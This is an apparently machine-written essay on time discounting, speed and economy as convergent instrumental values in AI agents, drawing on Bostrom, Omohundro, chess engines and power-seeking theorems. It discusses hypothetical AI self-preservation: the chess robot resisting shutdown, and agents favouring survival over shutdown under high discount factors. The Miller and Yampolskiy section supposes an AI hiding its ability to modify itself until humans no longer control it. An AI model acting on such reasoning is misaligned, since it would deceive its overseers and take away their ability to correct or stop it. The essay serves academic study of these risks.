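# Time discounting, speed and economy as instrumental values in AI agents

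## Time preference, instrumental values and the claim at issue

Time discounting means valuing a good thing less the later it comes. Economists use it to model how people choose between a smaller good now and a larger one later. AI researchers build it into reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. An agent that discounts has a reason to hurry, since the same success is worth less to it next week than today.

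Discounting may not be the main reason an agent would hurry. An agent that does not care when it achieves its goal may still want to finish soon, because its hardware could fail, its budget could run out, or somebody might switch it off first. If such reasons hold for nearly any goal, then speed, like survival and resources, is something almost every capable agent would want as a means to something else. Economy, the sparing use of resources, is a weaker candidate, because the best plan for many goals uses up everything within reach.

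### Final goals and instrumental values

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the motives of advanced AI systems, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is turned off, so it has a reason to resist being turned off, even though its designers never gave it the goal of surviving.

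The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into a general thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The thesis is attractive because it allows predictions about an agent whose final goals nobody knows.

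Bostrom discusses five convergent values. Self-preservation lets an agent keep working toward its goal. Goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals as they are, matters because a future self with other goals would work toward those instead. Cognitive enhancement improves decisions. The other two are technological perfection and resource acquisition.

Bostrom doesn't list speed or economy as separate instrumental values, but both fall under technological perfection, which at its simplest means finding more efficient ways to turn given inputs into valued outputs. His examples are algorithms that run an agent's mental functions faster on the same hardware, and engineering that puts up structures more quickly, with cheaper materials and less energy. The agent must weigh these gains against what it takes to obtain the technology and learn to use it. Time also appears under resource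 acquisition, alongside space, matter and free energy. Its inclusion there leaves unclear whether an agent would hurry, because an agent that treats time as a resource would want more of it, which is as much a reason to carry on for longer as to finish sooner.

Bostrom's thesis also infers that many agents will pursue something because it would help with many goals, and this inference may not hold. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help with many goals ("Goal Realization") from the claim that many agents will pursue it ("Goal Pursuit"). He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. The same doubt applies to haste, since an agent might consistently put accuracy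 or safety first even if finishing early would help with every goal it has.

### Discounted reward and average reward

Suppose an agent receives a reward r₁ at the first step, r₂ at the second, and so on. To compare plans it needs to turn each stream of rewards into a single number. Plain addition fails for an agent with no fixed end date because, as *AIXIjs* (2017), a guide to a software demonstration of reinforcement learning, notes, the sum will generally grow without limit. Practitioners use one of two replacements. The discounted sum is

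V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step late and as 8.1 if it comes two steps late. The average reward over m steps is

U = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

and contains no discount at all. Here are three plans, each three steps long, under both standards:

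| Plan | Rewards at steps 1, 2, 3 | Discounted sum (γ = 0.9) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed at once | 6, 0, 0 | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| Same success, later | 0, 0, 6 | 4.86 | 2.00 |
| Larger success, later | 0, 0, 7 | 5.67 | 2.33 |

The discounting agent takes a reward of 6 now instead of waiting for 7. An agent that maximizes average reward values 6 now and 6 later equally, so it waits for the 7.

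Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, regards this indifference to when rewards arrive as tolerable over a finite life but potentially catastrophic over an infinite one. He imagines an agent that can cash in only once, at any step k, for a reward of (k − 1)/k. The reward is 1/2 at step 2, 2/3 at step 3 and 9/10 at step 10. If there is a known last step, the agent cashes in then. If there is none, the agent can always get slightly more by waiting, so it waits forever and collects nothing. An agent that discounts with γ = 0.9 would cash in at step 4, where the discounted reward peaks at about 0.55. For steady streams of reward, the two standards differ much less. Hutter proves that the average reward over an infinite run equals the limit of the discounted value (scaled so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1) as the starting point moves later, provided both limits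 exist.

In continuous time, the counterpart of γ is the discount rate ρ (rho), and a reward's value falls as e^(−ρt), where t is the delay. A factor of 0.9 per step corresponds to a rate of about 0.105. This schedule takes off the same proportion for every unit of delay. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* credits Strotz with proving in 1955 that, if discounting depends only on how far off a reward is, this is the only schedule under which an agent never drops its plan merely because time has passed. People often lack this consistency. Many choose $100 now over $120 in a week, yet will wait the extra week when both sums are a year away.

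The discount factor also determines how far ahead an agent looks. The agent's effective horizon is the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen share ε of the total discount weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that, for a constant factor γ, this horizon is the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up. With ε = 0.5, the horizon is 7 steps for γ = 0.9, 14 for γ = 0.95 and 69 for γ = 0.99. A related measure, 1/(1 − γ), gives 10, 20 and 100. According to Hutter, an agent with γ = 0.95 cannot or will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

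These formulas describe how an agent weighs dates, but not why. Frank Ramsey, who developed the economic model along with Paul Samuelson, called discounting utility over time "ethically indefensible". Philosophers who share his view hold that the date of a good thing is not in itself a reason to care less about it. They accept that a distant good is often less certain, and that a rational person may value it less for that reason. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting* remarks that such a person is discounting for uncertainty, not for time.

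The same distinction applies to artificial agents. Built-in discounting is part of an agent's final goal. Derived discounting occurs when the final goal does not depend on timing, but the agent acts as if it discounted because delay brings risk or lost opportunities. An agent that wants only as much total reward as possible, and faces a one-in-ten chance of destruction between each step and the next, will choose exactly as the discounter with γ = 0.9 does in the table above. If the danger is removed, this agent stops hurrying, while the discounter hurries as before. An observer who sees only their choices cannot tell the two agents apart until the danger changes.

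### What counts as speed and what counts as economy

Discounting concerns when rewards arrive, but "speed" in everyday use can also mean the rate of output. A workshop that starts today and makes one chair a day has its first chair tonight. A rival that spends a month on tooling and then makes ten a day has a higher rate of output but finishes its first chair later. An agent that maximizes average reward per step cares about the rate. If a job gives a reward of 1 and takes three steps, doing such jobs back to back gives an average of 1/3, and cutting each job to two steps raises the average to 1/2 because the agent can start the next job sooner. If there is no next job and the average is taken over a fixed period, finishing early adds nothing.

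Computing speed is also different from reaching a goal at an earlier date, which is the kind of speed that discounting could explain. A program that runs twice as fast can deliver in half the time, or it can deliver on the same day after considering twice as many options. Bostrom has both uses in mind when he writes that extra computing resources could run a superintelligence faster and also for longer. An agent's desire for faster hardware is therefore weak evidence that it prefers to reach its goals earlier.

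"Economy" can mean using little or getting the most from each unit. Suppose an agent has ten kilograms of wire, enough for 10,000 one-gram paperclips. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it will use all the wire and waste none. If it wants exactly 32 paperclips, it could stop after using 32 grams, but Bostrom thinks it might not be so frugal. After making them, an agent that maximises its expected success could keep gathering resources to check the count repeatedly, so long as nothing else it could do was worth more to it. Economy as a possible convergent value is therefore best understood as using fewer resources for the same result. This definition doesn't specify what the agent does with the savings, and many agents would use them to get more of whatever they want.

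### From "basic drives" to a defensible claim

Discussion of such values in AI goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in February 2008. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The paper's abstract lists self-improvement, self-protection, the protection of the system's goals, and the acquisition and efficient use of resources. This list includes economy but not speed. Bostrom later objected to the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He pointed out that people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would call that a drive.

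In 2008 a blogger writing as Roko went further than Omohundro by proposing that people ought to adopt, as final goals, whatever a large majority of agents would pursue as means. He called this proposal "universal instrumental values" and considered the resulting morality more objective than one built from human tastes. One critic objected on Roko's blog that agents with opposed aims would each want such means for themselves and want their rivals to lack them. Roko replied that he had meant each agent considered in isolation.

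The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published a longer reply the same year. He argued that no action is universal, because for any button there is a possible mind whose goal is that nobody presses it. He also thought that means lose their point when they are turned into ends. For example, almost every agent finds travel useful, but an agent with travel as a final goal would drive around with no destination. Roko later accepted most of the criticism.

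Yudkowsky's argument about the button also applies to speed and economy. Not every possible agent values them, since it is easy to describe a mind that wants its project to finish as late as possible, or one that wants to burn as much fuel as it can. An agent could also value economy as an end in itself, like the AI mentioned in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

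Yudkowsky did allow that, given some way of weighting possible minds, one could probably find buttons that a large majority of them would press, such as one that supplied free energy. The claim worth testing is therefore the weaker one that, for most final goals and in most situations, an agent does better by finishing sooner, and likewise by using fewer resources, all else equal.

The qualifier "most" needs a weighting over goals, and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is one of several writers who supply a formal one. The qualifier "all else equal" is needed because haste usually causes errors or reduces output. The useful quantity is the most an agent would give up, in chance of success or in output, to finish one step sooner. An agent that is indifferent to dates will give up nothing. Tarsney shows that an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that picks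 the option it rates best on average, will accept a small enough risk to reach a position it strictly prefers. By the same reasoning, any such agent that strictly prefers to finish sooner will give up something to do so, though perhaps too little to affect what it does.

There are two competing views of why an agent would hurry. One is that its final goal values later success less than earlier success, so without discounting (γ = 1) it would have little reason to hurry. The other is that speed is a convergent instrumental value in Bostrom's sense. Delay exposes any project to breakdown, interference and missed chances, so even an agent whose final goal is indifferent to timing hurries, and built-in discounting only strengthens that preference.

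Perhaps neither view holds for every kind of goal. Delay may affect an agent that has to achieve something only once very differently from one that wants to produce as much as possible without end, or one that has to keep something in a certain state. For some of these goals, delay could make no difference, and for others the agent might do better to wait.

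## How discounting makes an agent prefer earlier success

The most direct explanation of an agent's haste is that its goal values success less the later it comes. This explanation allows exact predictions, because the discount factor determines how much the agent will give up to save a given number of steps.

### The price of delay

Take an agent with a one-off goal, meaning a goal that it achieves once and that is then complete. Immediate success is worth V to this agent. A plan that takes n steps and succeeds with probability p is worth

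p × γⁿ × V

If the same plan takes k steps longer, its value becomes p × γⁿ⁺ᵏ × V, which is the old value multiplied by γᵏ. Cutting the chance of success from p to p × γᵏ, with the finishing time unchanged, would reduce the value by the same amount. The agent therefore treats a delay of k steps like losing a fraction 1 − γᵏ of its chance of success.

An agent with discount factor γ would give up at most a fraction 1 − γ of its chance of success to finish one step sooner, or the same fraction of its output if the plan produces something measurable. This fraction is 1% at γ = 0.99, 0.1% at γ = 0.999, and zero at γ = 1.

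These small prices add up over a long plan. Suppose a fast plan takes 10 steps and succeeds 80% of the time, while a slow plan takes 40 steps and succeeds 95% of the time. With V = 1, the two plans compare as follows:

| Discount factor | Value of fast plan | Value of slow plan | Chance of success at which the fast plan would only tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 70% |
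| 0.999 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 95% |

At γ = 0.99 the agent picks the fast plan, and would still pick it if its chance of success were only 71%. At γ = 0.999 it picks the slow one. The plans break even when γ³⁰ = 0.80/0.95, or γ ≈ 0.994. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) points out that under this kind of discounting, a k-step delay has a relative weight of γᵏ whenever it occurs. Only the 30-step gap between the plans matters, so the agent would make the same choice if both started a thousand steps later.

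A designer choosing between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999 may not realise that the choice affects how strongly the agent favours speed. *Decoupling Time and Risk* lists several uses of the discount factor besides expressing a preference about time. It can represent an unknown end date, and it generally makes learning more stable because distant rewards are noisy and hard to estimate. A designer who lowers the discount factor γ to stabilise learning still gets an agent that gives up reliability for speed. Other designers want the agent to favour speed. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes it as sensible to give autonomous agents a preference for earlier rewards, so that they find the shortest paths and save time and energy. In that case, the designer values speed as a means, but it becomes part of the agent's final goal.

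If haste comes from discounting, an agent that doesn't discount should be in no hurry, at least where delay does no harm. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games by playing against itself, fits this prediction. It is optimised only for the final result. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) examined how it plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In one winning position, every available move had an estimated value above 0.99, and AlphaZero did not clearly favour the moves that would win soonest. It sometimes seems to waste moves when it rates the game as won. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) reports that AlphaZero also took a slow route to checkmate in a game of chess where stalemate counted as a win, and gives the same reason, that it is optimised only for the result.

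So strong planning ability did not by itself produce haste. The evidence comes only from board games, though, where nobody can take away a winning position while the player delays.

### A fixed penalty for each step

Designers can also make an agent hurry by subtracting a fixed amount c from its reward for every step it takes. If a plan of n steps has probability p of winning a prize of value V, it is then worth p × V − c × n, assuming it runs its full length whether or not it succeeds. Saving one step is worth c, however large the prize. Under discounting, saving one step is worth a fixed share of the plan's value, so the benefit grows in proportion to the prize.

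The difference shows up when the stakes rise. Here are the same two plans for an agent that pays 0.01 per step and for an agent that discounts with γ = 0.99:

| Prize | Agent | Value of fast plan | Value of slow plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays 0.01 per step | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 1 | Discounts, γ = 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 100 | Pays 0.01 per step | 79.9 | 94.6 |
| 100 | Discounts, γ = 0.99 | 72.4 | 63.6 |

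With a prize of 1, both agents choose the fast, less reliable plan. With a prize of 100, the agent with a step penalty chooses the slow, reliable plan, as it would for any prize above 2. The discounting agent still chooses the fast one. A step penalty therefore makes an agent rush only when the prize is small, while a discounting agent accepts the same loss of reliability whatever the prize.

The penalty can also make giving up the best choice, which discounting alone cannot do. If the prize is only 0.3, the slow plan is worth 0.285 − 0.40 = −0.115. If that were the only plan available, and giving up would stop the penalties, the agent would do best to give up at once. Discounting shrinks a prize towards zero but never below it, so it gives an agent no reason to abandon a plan that involves no penalties along the way.

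### Why the same discount factor makes an agent put off costs

Discounting shrinks bad outcomes as well as good ones. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 counts as 74 if it comes 30 steps from now. The agent would therefore accept a penalty of 135 at step 30 to avoid a penalty of 100 now. People similarly tend to want good outcomes sooner and bad ones later, as *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* notes.

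A discounting agent puts off unpleasant work that it can separate from the benefit, but it starts a worthwhile project right away even if the unpleasant part comes first. Suppose a project gives a reward of −10 at the start and 15 thirty steps later. At γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth 11.1 at the start, so the project is worth 1.1. Starting one step late would multiply that 1.1 by 0.99, so the agent starts immediately. If the later reward were so distant that the total fell below zero, the agent would never start, so discounting can also prevent investment. If the agent is instead rewarded on delivery and must clean up the site within the following 50 steps, it will deliver as early as it can and clean up on the last permitted step.

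A fixed step penalty has the opposite effect from discounting when a loss is unavoidable. If an agent is certain to lose 100 and also loses 1 for every step until then, waiting ten steps raises its total loss to 110, so it prefers to take the loss immediately. An agent that instead discounts with γ = 0.99 prefers to wait, because a loss of 100 ten steps away counts as only about 90.

Discounting can therefore explain why an agent hurries towards things it wants, but not a general preference for getting things done. If an agent pays its debts as promptly as it collects its rewards, it must have some reason other than discounting to pay them early.

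### Do chess programs discount?

In an online forum debate, Tim Tyler argued that limited resources lead every kind of agent to discount. His example was the weak chess program, which searches only a few moves ahead, falls for sacrifices and behaves as though it valued short-term gains over long-term results. Another commenter replied that chess was a bad example, because the object is to win and it makes no difference whether that takes 5 moves or 50. Tyler answered that chess programs do discount, and that this is why they prefer mate in 20 moves to mate in 100. The other commenter maintained that how much an agent cares about the future is settled before any question of how it should calculate, and neither persuaded the other.

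Chess programs prefer the faster mate, as Tyler said. In the 2021 source code of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, a forced mate scores 32,000 points minus one point for every ply, or turn by one player, that it takes to deliver. Mate in 20 moves takes 39 plies and scores 31,961, while mate in 100 takes 199 plies and scores 31,801. The losing side scores −32,000 plus one point per ply, so a losing engine delays mate for as long as it can. Chess Programming Wiki's *Checkmate* reports that most programs do something similar.

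This scoring is not strictly discounting, because each ply subtracts one point from a winning score, as a step penalty would, instead of a fixed proportion of the remaining value. But it treats losses much as discounting does, since delay moves a bad score towards zero. A plain step penalty would make the losing side prefer to lose sooner.

The deduction is also too small to make the engine take risks. A mate in 246 plies, the longest the code provides for, still scores 31,754, while the constant for a known win with no mate in view is 10,000. Stockfish will therefore never give up a proven mate for a quicker one that is only likely. Its preference for speed only breaks ties between wins, whereas the discounter in the two-plan example accepted a chance of success 15 percentage points lower to save 30 steps. Later versions treat tablebase wins (positions that a stored database lists as won)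 in the same way. Since version 16, Stockfish has reported such a win as an advantage of 200 pawns, minus a hundredth of a pawn for each ply needed to reach it.

The other commenter was right that the rules of chess give no credit for a fast win. A program prefers one only if its author builds in that preference. In *Godfrey Heathcote's (1902) 2-move mate*, lithander explains that the engine MinimalChess began to prefer shorter mates only with version 0.6.1. The previous version would have stopped searching at a longer one. Looking for the shortest mate also doesn't improve an engine's results much. Chess Programming Wiki's *Mate Distance Pruning* describes a shortcut that skips any line of play too long to contain a quicker mate than the one already found, and says that it adds little playing strength because it operates only when the game is already decided.

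Programmers still have a practical reason to add a preference for earlier success. A program that looks only for the best result within reach, regardless of when it comes, has no reason to take a gain now if it can take the same gain later, so it may postpone the gain indefinitely. In a 2014 tournament game, the chess engine Rookie had a king and rook against a lone king, an elementary win, but drew under the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. It was searching about 20 plies ahead, which was too few to find a forced mate but more than it needed to reach the position it rated best. Lines that wasted several moves first therefore scored as well as lines that made progress. Rookie usually won such endings when it had less time and so searched less deeply. Some programmers who discussed the game suspected that a bug also contributed.

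One remedy is to penalize delay on all gains, not only on checkmate. *Micro-Max 4.0* (Muller, 2007) describes a tiny chess program that adds one point to a player's score whenever the search predicts a worse position than the current one. The bonus grows with each move the loss is delayed. Since one player's loss is the other's gain, the winning side's gain shrinks by one point for each move it waits. This is about a hundredth of a pawn, which is worth 99 points in this program.

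Rookie's failure also shows why Tyler's two examples do not belong together. Searching only a short distance ahead is different from valuing the future less, and it need not produce haste. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an extreme case, an agent that weights the present step and the next one equally and ignores everything later. If this agent is offered a one-time reward that keeps growing, like the one in Hutter's example, it never collects, because at every step it would get slightly more by waiting one more step. An agent that discounts by a constant γ does collect. Lattimore and Hutter observe that game programs that search to a fixed depth have the same kind of horizon, although this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely, because most games don't reward waiting in this way.

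We can tell the two explanations apart by giving the engine more computing power. An engine that takes a pawn because the trap lies beyond its search depth will stop once it searches deeply enough. But it will still prefer mate in 20 to mate in 100, since it can compare the two only after it has found both.

### Hyperbolic discounting and agents that change their minds

Under a constant γ, an agent's price of delay is the same for near and distant success. Under hyperbolic discounting it is not. A reward t steps away has the weight

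1 / (1 + kt)

where k sets how steeply the weight falls at first. With k = 1, the agent would give up half its chance of success to succeed now instead of one step from now, but only a twelfth of it to succeed in 10 steps instead of 11. It is extremely hasty about what is close and fairly patient about what is far off.

This combination produces preference reversals. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of an agent with k = 1 that must choose on Tuesday between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the 16 is one day away and counts as 8, while the 30 is two days away and counts as 10, so the agent wants to wait. On Tuesday the rewards are the same, but the 16 now counts in full and the 30 counts as 15, so the agent takes the 16.

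The choice between a fast plan and a reliable one can flip in the same way. One example, with k = 0.01, is the choice between the 10-step plan with an 80% chance of success and the 40-step plan with a 95% chance. At 100 steps before the start, the slow plan is worth 0.40 and the fast one 0.38, so the agent intends to use the slow plan. The two are equal in value 50 steps before the start. At the start, the fast plan is worth 0.73 and the slow one 0.68, so the agent chooses the fast plan. Such an agent could favor the slow plan whenever it plans far ahead and still choose the fast one nearly every time it acts.

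Preferences about costs also reverse, but towards delay. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the example of an agent that buys a gym membership because it plans to exercise, then prefers to go home once it has the membership. Miller and Yampolskiy describe someone who plans each day to play video games now and clean their room tomorrow. If they don't foresee that they will change their mind the next day, they may never clean it.

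In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) built a reinforcement-learning agent that acts on approximately hyperbolic discount weights while still using standard learning methods. *Decoupling Time and Risk* objects that this work overlooked the need for the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to depend on time. A fixed rule can't represent an agent that prefers $1 today to $1.10 one step later, but prefers the $1.10 when both payments are a year further away.

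Economists commonly call these preferences irrational because someone could profit from an agent's changes of mind. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, argues instead that discounting at a varying rate is often rational. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting* adds that an agent can want to wait when both rewards are distant, but not when one is immediate, without ever reversing a choice. If it sticks to its original choice as the date approaches, nobody can exploit it. An agent can also act as though it discounts hyperbolically when it has no preference about dates. Suppose a perfectly patient agent estimates future results by running simulations that get noisier with distance. It should rely less on a distant estimate and more on its prior expectation, so its choices will respond less to distant gains. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion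 to distance, its behavior will match hyperbolic discounting. Better forecasts would make it act more patiently, which they would not do if the discounting were built into its goal.

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an agent with built-in discounting can't trust its later self to carry out its present plans, and must treat that later self in some respects as another agent with different aims. In the two-plan example, an agent looking 100 steps ahead would want to remove the fast option before it became tempting. It would accept a drop in the slow plan's chance of success from 95% to just above 91% to do so.

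Miller and Yampolskiy consider several ways for an advanced AI system to deal with this. The cleanest is to edit its own goal. If m is the number of steps since the edit, the new weight for a reward t steps away is 1/(1 + t + m). For an edit made on Monday, m is 1 on Tuesday, so the 16 available that day counts as 8 and the 30 due on Wednesday counts as 10, as they did on Monday, and the agent waits. This works because each weight is now fixed to a calendar date instead of changing as the date gets closer. More generally, Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's plans stay consistent in every environment if and only if it keeps the same relative weights on future dates as it ages. Strotz's result is the special case in which the weights depend only on how far off a reward is.

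The agent might not make the edit. Miller and Yampolskiy list six possible reasons:

- Its creators may have prevented it from changing its goal.
- It may dislike such changes in themselves, or be unable to make one without giving up something else it values.
- It may be able to bind its later self by other means.
- It may want to hide its ability to modify itself until humans no longer control it.
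- Even a few nanoseconds spent on the edit could cost it resources, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying some of them out of reach.
- Relativity may deprive it of a single clock by which to count the steps since the edit.

An agent with inconsistent time preferences might bind its later self to the current plan by deliberately reducing that self's intelligence and resources, or by corrupting its information, so that the later self would find it safer to follow the plan than to trust its own judgement. Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental values includes better thinking and more resources. This agent would still have the usual reasons to want both, but it would also have a reason to keep them from its later self.

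How often this would happen depends on how common such agents are. Miller and Yampolskiy think that a goal which emerged unpredictably would almost certainly be inconsistent over time, since most possible discount functions are. But this assumes that each possible function is equally likely to emerge, and they offer no evidence for that. Their argument is stronger for an AI system that copied its goals from people, since many people already have inconsistent time preferences. They urge programmers who can choose the goal to make it consistent. That would remove the conflict between the agent's present and future selves but not its haste, because an agent with γ = 0.9 is consistent over time and still strongly prefers earlier success.

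## How discounting changes investment and the pursuit of power

A preference for earlier success affects how much an agent builds as well as when it finishes. Resources the agent uses today can't grow into more later. An agent that cares little about later success therefore tends to use what it has at once, so it finishes small projects quickly and seldom starts large ones.

Suppose an agent that wants paperclips can make 1,000 by hand now, or spend ten years building a factory and then make 10,000. At a discount rate ρ per year, the factory plan is worth 10,000 × e^(−10ρ). This falls below 1,000 once ρ passes 23% a year, so a more impatient agent makes its paperclips by hand and ends up with a tenth as many. Bostrom likewise lists a very high discount rate among the reasons even a superintelligence with no rivals might not develop a useful technology.

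### When to invest and when to convert

The factory is a single project, but the choice between growing and producing can be modelled more generally. Let an agent's resources grow at a rate g for as long as it reinvests everything. At some date T it stops and converts the whole stock into whatever it wants. The stock has by then grown by a factor of e^(gT), while discounting has reduced the value of each unit by a factor of e^(−ρT). Compared with converting immediately, waiting until T is worth

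e^(gT) × e^(−ρT) = e^((g−ρ)T)

If g is below ρ, this number shrinks as T grows, and the agent should convert now. If g is above ρ, the agent should keep investing. With growth of 5% a year, the results are:

| Discount rate | Convert now | Convert after 20 years | Convert after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2.2 | 55 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.37 | 0.007 |

In every row, the stock grows to 148 times its original size in 100 years, but the agent in the last row values that future stock at less than a hundredth of what it could have today.

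In this model, a very small difference in how agents value next year can completely change what they do. An agent with a discount rate of 4.9% invests everything, while one with a rate of 5.1% invests nothing. The patient agent also never has a reason to stop investing, which is the problem Hutter found in agents that don't discount. Both results come from assuming that growth never slows. Real opportunities run out, and an agent whose growth keeps slowing should invest until the growth rate falls to its discount rate, then convert.

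### Expansion at the speed of light

Even an agent with perfect technology would eventually face slower growth, because it can't expand faster than light. The region it can reach is at most a sphere whose radius grows steadily, so the volume grows like t³. If resources grow in step with volume, converting at date T is worth

T³ × e^(−ρT)

which is highest at T = 3/ρ. A stock that grows like t³ is growing at a rate of 3/t, which is 3% a year at year 100 and 1% at year 300. An agent with a discount rate of 1% should therefore convert at year 300. An agent with a rate of 10% should convert at year 30, when it has reached only a thousandth of the volume.

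The figure of 3/ρ is rough, since matter isn't spread evenly through space. Bostrom expects growth to come in spurts as an expanding civilization reaches new planets, stars and galaxies. While the civilization fills the disc of the Milky Way, he thinks the amount it gains per year would rise roughly in proportion to t, so the total would grow like t². If growth followed that pattern throughout, the best date would be 2/ρ, or 200 years at 1%. Growth would stop when the accelerating expansion of the universe carried everything else out of reach, so even an agent that doesn't discount would gain no more resources by waiting past that point.

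Bostrom explains why a discounting agent need not stop expanding at 3/ρ. Resources that arrive in the distant future have a present value close to zero, but so do the resources the agent would use at that time to fetch them. Suppose the agent could launch a self-copying space probe 100 million years from now. Discounting shrinks the value of what the launch uses and the value of what the probe finds by almost the same factor, so the ratio between them is about the same as for a launch today.

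An agent must spend resources on a space probe before it gets anything back, so the more it discounts the future, the more the probe must return to be worth launching. If the delay is 100 years, an agent with a discount rate of 1% a year needs the probe to return about 2.7 times the resources spent on it. At 10%, the agent needs about 22,000 times those resources. A probe that gives access to a whole planetary system could easily return that much, so even fairly impatient agents would keep launching probes.

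The date of 3/ρ applies only to an agent that has to convert all its resources at once. An agent that can convert some while the rest keep growing would start producing early and continue to expand. Discounting would then reduce the share it reinvests without ending its interest in more resources. This depends on expansion taking few resources. Bostrom adds that an agent without the technology to expand this way may find that acquiring more isn't worth any investment.

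### Power-seeking theorems and the discount factor

The growth model applies to an agent whose goal uses up resources. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied agents whose goal is unknown. They considered worlds with a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and asked which actions are best under most reward assignments. They defined a state's power as the best reward per step that an agent could obtain from there onwards, with later steps discounted by γ, averaged across reward assignments.

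One of their examples is a fork with three exits. The left exit leads through an entrance to a room with two states. The agent can stay in the lower state indefinitely, but from the upper state it must move straight back down. The right exit leads through an entrance to a room where the agent can stay in either of two states or move between them. The third exit leads to shutdown, which the agent can never leave. The agent cannot return to the fork after taking any exit.

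An agent with γ close to 0 considers only the reward at the next step. Turner and colleagues point out that if all rewards come independently from the same distribution, left and right are then equally likely to be best. The extra freedom in the right-hand room comes too late to matter. At γ = 1, which they treat as maximizing average reward, the agent considers only where it will end up. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a direct calculation gives the following chances that each exit is best:

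| Discount factor | Left | Right | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 29% | 47% | 24% |

A patient agent is most likely to choose the room with more options. It is also less likely than an impatient agent to choose shutdown, although shutdown is still the best exit for nearly a quarter of reward assignments.

Turner and colleagues prove part of this pattern for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. The right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand room, plus one more place to stay. If a reward assignment makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of matching states in the two rooms makes right the better choice. So among the rearrangements that favour one side, at most half favour left. The proof requires one part of the world to contain an exact copy of the options in another, and Turner and colleagues admit that this condition is hard to satisfy.

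Their results for γ = 1 require only that the long-run options match, which happens in many more environments. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies stays in one "game over" state, while a player who survives can reach thousands of others. Most reward assignments therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

Much less is proved about agents with γ just below 1, such as 0.99. Turner and colleagues show that power changes smoothly with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave open whether such actions are also best for most reward assignments. They conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

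The action that leads to more power isn't always best for most reward assignments, even at γ = 1. In another of their small worlds, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and a second leads to a state with power 2/3, but the first is best for only a third of reward assignments. Power is an average, so a few very good outcomes can raise it for one action even though the other is best more often.

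Patience also matters in a later theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which Thorstad examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Suppose an agent in an unfamiliar situation has learned rewards that make shutting down the best choice. If the reward for being shut down is swapped with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, shutting down is no longer best, provided the discount factor γ is high enough. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce either set of rewards, which would make resistance to shutdown common in such situations. Thorstad finds that assumption implausible because trained systems apply what they learned in familiar situations to new ones.

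### What Thorstad's objections leave standing

In his other 2026 paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad criticizes the use of Turner and colleagues' theorems as evidence that AI systems would disempower humanity. He argues that the theorems concern how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, whatever those are, rather than disempowerment. An agent that wants to save whales could equally have power in this sense. He also argues that avoiding shutdown falls far short of seizing everyone else's resources. Turner and colleagues connect the two with their conjecture about resources, for which Thorstad finds little argument.

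He next objects that a trivial change to the world can reverse the result. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland offers more options than either room, so the same reasoning implies that most reward assignments favour going there. If Dreamland had ten states that the agent could stay in or move between, it would be the best exit for 76% of random reward assignments at γ = 1. Either this is an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

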